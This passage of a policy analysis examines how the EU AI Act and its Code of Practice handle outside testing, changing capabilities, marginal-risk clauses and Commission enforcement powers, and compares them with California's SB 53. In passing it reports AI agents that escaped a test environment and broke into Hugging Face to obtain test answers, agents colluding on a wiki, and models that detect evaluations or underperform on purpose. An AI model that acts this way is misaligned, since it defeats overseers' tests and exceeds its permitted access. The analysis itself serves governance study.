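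Security is the most serious problem. CCIA Europe warned that the second draft would jeopardise trade secrets and introduce measures that "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models". A model without safeguards is the version criminals would most like to steal. It can also cause damage during testing, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Each additional organisation that runs such tests is another place where theft or damage could happen, and a small research group probably has weaker defences than OpenAI.

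However, the agents in that case escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, so keeping outsiders away would not have prevented the escape. The Code also lets companies choose fewer evaluators and impose stricter security for the version with the fewest safeguards, such as requiring evaluators to work on company premises. Those restrictions are a better response than refusing access altogether.

The main argument for outside testing is that otherwise the same company designs the tests, runs them, decides whether the results are acceptable and earns money if they are. The AI Office can evaluate models itself, but its staff is too small to examine every new one closely. Outside testing is an imperfect remedy, because the company still selects the evaluators, who may soften their criticism to be invited back.

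The German wiki case and the disputed RubyGems case offer some indirect evidence that outsiders notice things companies miss or don't disclose. The researchers who uncovered them were following traces on public websites, so their work shows the value of outside scrutiny in general but provides little evidence about whether a month of testing before release would find dangers that a company's own testers had missed. The Commission's August 2026 questions about evaluators' access and what companies do with outside recommendations should give it a better idea of current practice.

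### Different legal answers before and after release

For testing before release, the Code prescribes a method of meeting a requirement already in the Act, which Article 56(2)(d) allows a code to do. The drafters therefore had a legal basis for including outside testing, even if legislators had declined to make it compulsory for everyone. A company that has not signed the Code can still test internally if it can show that its own testing is good enough. The Commission would undo the legislators' choice only if it required outside evaluators for all non-signatories, whatever the model or the risk.

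The Code's rules for the period after a model's release come much closer to adding a new duty. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model and assess the risks, but not to give outside researchers free access to the model and let them publish the results. Although such research helps the provider with its continuing duty to assess risks from the model's use, the provider could learn the same things by hiring testers under contract. The right to publish mainly benefits the public and other researchers.

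Meta, unlike the signatories, has not accepted these terms. The Commission can ask Meta how it knows what its released models can do, and can appoint its own experts if the answer is inadequate. It would struggle to find a basis in Article 55 for ordering Meta to give independent researchers a version without safeguards.

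## How the rules can follow new capabilities

Legislators finished the AI Act in 2024 and independent experts finished the Code in 2025, so both wrote for models that companies have since replaced. Rules can fall behind by leaving out a new danger or by prescribing methods that stop working on newer models. Companies and officials can update the methods without a vote, but only the EU's legislators can change the definition of systemic risk.

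### The case for flexibility

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits AI agents badly because legislators finished it before companies used agents widely. It judges a system's performance by accuracy, consistency and robustness, which are poor measures for a program that plans and acts on its own. It also contains relatively little on malicious misuse. The Code, which is easier to write than a law, came a year later and has already filled that gap by requiring extensive measures against misuse.

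Legislators also can't name a danger that nobody has seen yet. If Article 3(65) had listed only the risks people worried about in 2023, companies could have ignored any newer ones, and the law would have covered the most novel models least. An open definition with a separate code avoids this problem.

An article on Mondaq argues that the Act was designed for this kind of acceleration because it classifies the strongest models by their abilities, not their uses, and compares such a model to a jet engine that can power many kinds of aircraft. Its test case is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that let people without formal security training find software flaws and build working attacks. Anthropic gave access only to vetted partners, a safety measure the Code suggests. The 2025 rules fit this model, but it was an easy test because offensive hacking had been on the drafters' list since their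 first draft, and Anthropic may have had its own reasons for restricting access.

Flexible rules can also become lighter, whereas fixed rules would keep companies running tests that are no longer useful. According to a European Commission Q&A, the set of models with systemic risk may change as the state of the art progresses and society adapts to more advanced models. Recital (f) of the Code's safety chapter leaves room for companies to use more efficient methods that achieve equal or better safety.

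In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), the Commission's advisers on science and ethics recommend that regulation evolve in step with AI. They don't make this depend on a new law. They want the EU to enforce the existing Act effectively and to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them. They also want people to learn from near misses, which the Code's drafters had removed from the reporting rules.

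### The case against

Under the EU principle of legal certainty, a company must be able to know in advance what a rule requires, especially if breaking it can lead to a fine. A standard that changes with the technology makes this harder. The drafters cut much of the detail from the Code, which left companies less certain of what it requires. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* says that the final text puts more weight on general principles, and that for now there is a "lack of clarity" about what a company's risk framework should contain. Industry had called earlier drafts too prescriptive. More detail makes rules easier to follow but puts them out of date sooner, so no draft could have satisfied both complaints.

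The democratic objection has a basis in the EU treaties. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators can let the Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law and must settle the essential ones themselves. This limit protects others as well as companies, because officials who can tighten a rule informally can loosen it the same way. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the Act's reliance on codes and standards gives providers wide discretion and could weaken the constraints on agents.

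The third objection is that rule changes can impose costs companies have not budgeted for. A company plans a large training run months ahead, and the AI Office may later expect a new kind of test. The Commission's Q&A, citing Epoch AI, puts the cost of training a model at the 10^25 threshold at tens of millions of euros. That figure indicates the investment in the smallest models presumed to have systemic risk, but it doesn't include the cost of compliance or what a rule change would add. Without an estimate of that added cost, the objection justifies giving companies notice of changes, but not freezing the rules.

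Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, so providers know before they invest that test methods will develop. They have no similar warning that officials might add a new category of risk. The objections about certainty, democracy and cost are therefore much stronger against widening the definition of systemic risk than against improving the tests.

### Who can change what

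| Route | Who decides | Speed | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State of the art" and purposive interpretation | The company first, then the AI Office if it checks | Immediate | The Act's definitions |
| AI Office guidance and the Signatory Taskforce | The AI Office, after discussion with signatories in the Taskforce | Weeks or months | The wording of the Act or the Code |
| Review of the Code (Article 56(8)) | Those who redraft it; the Commission then judges whether it is adequate | No fixed date; probably months | The duties in Article 55 |
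| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel sends it; the Commission decides whether to act | As soon as the panel has its reasons ready | Any company's duties |
| Evaluations and measures (Articles 92 and 93) | The AI Office and the Commission | Probably months | The rules for other companies |
| Periodic evaluation (Article 112) | The Commission reports and can propose amendments | First general report due by August 2029 | Anything, until legislators act |
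| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | About eight months for the 2026 amendment | Only the EU treaties limit it |

The rules can follow new capabilities fastest through the phrase "state of the art". The glossary of the Code's safety chapter, on the Future of Life Institute's page, defines it as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. Signatories must meet at least this standard when they evaluate models and when they model and estimate risks. Suppose a company tests hacking ability with a written quiz, and a year later researchers routinely give models tools and a realistic network to attack. The quiz no longer meets the standard, even though the Code's text is the same. Under recital (a), the company can still use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk.

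The glossary separates this standard from "best practice", which is what the providers of such models accept among themselves. The distinction should stop companies from setting a slow pace together, but a few laboratories still influence the standard because they do much of the research that defines the forefront. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling companies what to choose.

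*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds, for example, that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The Code's flexibility allows this, so two companies could both claim state-of-the-art testing and give the AI Office results that it cannot compare.

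Purposive interpretation, which recital (i) requires, works just as quickly. A signatory or the AI Office can read an unclear measure in the way that best serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, within the limits of the Act's definitions. Recital (g) also asks signatories to consider where research and adoption are heading when they identify risks, rather than wait for a dangerous ability to appear.

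Guidance from the AI Office is nearly as quick, and it matters more to signatories than its legal status suggests because they have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with it. The European Commission's October 2026 study of Commitment 8 is a milder example, which sets priorities for carrying out a short commitment and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Meta has not agreed to follow such documents in its interpretation, though GovAI notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses non-signatories' methods.

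### Marginal-risk clauses

The Signatory Taskforce's July 2026 meeting also dealt with marginal-risk clauses, a harder question than usage data. Some companies' safety frameworks contain these clauses, which cover the case where a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. For example, a company may have promised not to release a model with strong hacking skills until a certain safeguard is ready. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without that safeguard, the company could release its own model under the clause, on the ground that it adds little to the existing danger.

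Criminals who can already use a rival's model gain little from a second, similar one, and a company that holds back its model may lose customers without protecting anybody. But every company can use a rival's model to justify releasing its own, so the least careful company sets the level of safety for all. Several similar models may also be more dangerous than one, for example if each has different weaknesses in its safeguards.

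The AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE. Digital Magazin describes strict requirements for evidence and procedure, but says the AI Office has not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

The AI Office's reading fits well with Commitment 4, which governs whether a risk is acceptable, even though that commitment doesn't mention marginal risk. Signatories must show that the risks *stemming from the model* are acceptable, and a competitor's behaviour doesn't change what a company's own model can do. Even the exemption from outside testing for "similarly safe or safer" models should not help a company that points to a reckless rival, because the rival's model would not qualify as a reference.

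The office published its account 17 days after the meeting, with no vote and no change to the text. Here the flexibility favoured safety, but the office could have adopted a more lenient reading just as quickly.

### Reviewing the Code

Article 56(8), in the original wording that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", particularly in light of emerging standards. It doesn't specify how often codes should be reviewed or who should revise them. A revised code can add or drop commitments or change the four specified risks, but it can't change the Act. The Commission would also have to judge the revised code adequate for it to offer the same benefits as the old one.

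The chairs of the safety chapter wanted something more definite. In their July 2025 statement, they proposed:

- a review at regular intervals, such as every two years, with input from independent experts but less work than the original drafting;
- emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases";
- continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology develops;
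- a technical foresight unit in the AI Office.

The chairs said a fixed schedule would give providers predictability, which responds to the industry's concern about certainty. Two years is a long time between reviews when companies replace their best models every few months, but the state-of-the-art standard would keep methods up to date in the meantime.

Emergency updates are legally awkward because a company that signed the 2025 text promised to follow that text. It's hard to see how a voluntary document could immediately bind a signatory to new commitments unless the company had agreed in advance to accept them. The Commission could respond to a real emergency with more legal certainty by using its powers over the model concerned.

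The foresight unit was a response to a problem the chairs had seen first-hand. The AI Office's staff were excellent but always working towards urgent deadlines, and it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI and think about the consequences for the office. The situation may have improved. According to Uuk, in November 2026 the AI Office presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders. That presentation alone doesn't prove that the office has a permanent team doing this work.

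### Acting on a single model

The Commission can respond to a new danger in a particular model before anyone revises a list. Article 90, as published on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, lets the scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The panel must give its reasons and the relevant facts, but it doesn't have to show that the danger is one of the Code's four risks or that the model is already classified as having systemic risk. The Commission may act on an alert but doesn't have to, and the panel can't order anything itself.

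Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert. The AI Office doesn't need to suspect a company of breaking a rule to investigate systemic risks, so it can test a model for an ability that nobody foresaw in 2025. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means, and a company that refuses risks a fine.

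These requests cover only a stated purpose and period, which is probably why some governments want more. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. A permanent presence like that would be hard to base on Article 92 and would probably need new legislation.

Article 93 gives the Commission power to request measures. On the European Commission's *Article 93* page, point (a) concerns compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which set the general duties of model providers. Article 55 isn't mentioned. Point (b) allows the Commission to request mitigation of systemic risks only if an evaluation under Article 92 has led to "serious and substantiated concern". Point (c) allows it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect good evidence before accepting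 the most drastic of these measures.

A company can avoid such a request by offering commitments in a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. The Commission and one company could therefore agree on detailed duties for a new danger without any change to the Act or the Code. A competitor with a similar model would not have those duties until the Commission dealt with it too.

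By late November 2026, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond asking questions. Uuk reports that an open letter from The Future Society and its partners urged EU leaders to ensure the Commission follows up with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter calls 2026 a "seismic shift" in systemic risk, but it mainly calls for full enforcement of the existing rules, not a broader definition.

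### Why only the legislators can rewrite the definition

Amending the definition in Article 3(65) requires the same procedure as adopting the Act. The Commission proposes a change, and Parliament and the Council must both agree to it. The Commission can amend some parts of the Act by itself through delegated acts, but only those listed in Article 97, which do not include the definitions in Article 3. It can change which models are covered by moving the computation threshold, but it cannot change the definition of the risks by itself.

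The legislators could hardly have delegated the power to change the definition anyway. It decides which risks the providers of the most powerful models must assess and mitigate or face large fines. Few elements of this part of the Act, if any, are more essential, and Article 290 of the treaty reserves essential elements for the legislators. Guidance can explain the word "specific", and the EU Court of Justice can settle its meaning, but neither can remove it from the definition.

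The European Commission's *Article 112* page shows the Act's text before the July 2026 amendment. That version requires the Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, but it sets no yearly review for systemic risk. The Commission must assess the AI Office's powers and resources by 2 August 2028 and deliver its first report on the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029. Paragraph 10 also requires it to propose amendments "if necessary" in light of developments in technology, so it doesn't have to wait for 2029.

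Legislators can move faster than they did on the original Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, according to the compliance website Agent Liability EU, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later. However, legislators were under pressure to postpone the high-risk rules before those rules began to apply in August.

In the same law, legislators responded to a new kind of misuse by banning AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. Under the text in the Council of the EU's document, if a system is not meant to create such material, the ban applies only if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to prepare, according to the *Digital Omnibus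 on AI* page of an information site on the Act. The Code mentions both kinds of material only as examples for companies to consider. The ban is clearer and sets a date, but it covers only the misuse that legislators already knew about.

### The 2025 lists against the events of 2026

The capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk are now old enough for a first test.

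The drafters' list covered autonomous hacking through its entries for offensive cyber capabilities, the ability to operate autonomously, long-term planning and tool use. It also included a tendency to "lawlessness", meaning action without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legal interests. That fairly describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test.

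The four specified risks fit that incident less well. Cyber offence mainly concerns helping malicious people, and none were involved. Loss of control fits only partly, because OpenAI could shut its agents down once it understood what they were doing. A company could reasonably assess the danger under either heading, but a careless company could leave it out of both.

The drafters also listed a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated", and the glossary counts deliberate underperformance in a test as deception. Models that notice tests have become a practical problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in one of its tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

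The drafters foresaw that models might be able to evade oversight, but much of the Code relies on evaluations that this ability undermines. Companies must allow a safety margin for the limits of their tests, and the quality standard for evaluations includes techniques to measure or reduce the ability. The Code does not specify what a company should do if no such technique works.

Automated AI research is on the list too, together with self-improvement. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Signatories must describe in their Model Report how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so the AI Office should receive this information from each of them. The drafters anticipated this ability but may not have expected it to develop so quickly. If AI speeds up model development,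 the technology will change more between the reviews held every two years than the chairs expected.

The rules also cover groups of agents, since the propensities include "colluding" with other AI systems and conflicting with them. The behaviour of the OpenAI agents on the German wiki is close to what the drafters had in mind.

Other developments found gaps in the Code:

- Commitment 6, on security, protects a model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. It isn't designed to protect outsiders from a model that escapes during a test. The general duty to take safety measures covers this, but none of the examples listed there mentions secure test environments.
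- New models may be getting harder to monitor, one of the subjects of the Commission's November questions. The Code lists a lack of transparency as a source of risk and treats hidden reasoning as something to monitor, but it contains no commitment to keep that reasoning readable.
- Companies now release some models only to trusted users. The Code lists this as a safety measure. GovAI finds that evaluations of biological risk have focused on ordinary release and examined such programmes less consistently, although they can change the risk.

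Seventeen months is a short time to test the lists, and they were easy to satisfy because the drafters worded many items broadly. Companies also only have to consider a listed item as a possible source of risk. Even so, the main surprises of 2026 did not require a new definition of systemic risk. They weakened tests, monitoring and containment, which the Code regulates through standards that can change without legislation. These events therefore support flexible methods much more than a flexible definition.

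### California's fixed definition

California chose a more precise definition. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

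- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A company can apply this definition much more easily than Article 3(65). The definition excludes biased hiring software and election manipulation. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up from thousands of small acts, like the agents' edits to the German wiki. The Hugging Face break-in matches the second kind of conduct, but the reported damage was far below the threshold. A developer would still have to consider whether a similar break-in could do much more harm.

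SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" in light of new technology, research and standards. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The state legislature decides whether to make any recommended changes.

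Both laws therefore allow the set of companies they cover to change, and both leave the definition of the danger to legislators. If a new kind of danger emerges, a developer in California can leave it out of its assessment of catastrophic risk until the legislature amends the list. In the EU, the same developer may already have to assess it, because Article 3(65) does not list particular dangers. But the developer first has to work out whether the danger is "specific" to the most advanced models.
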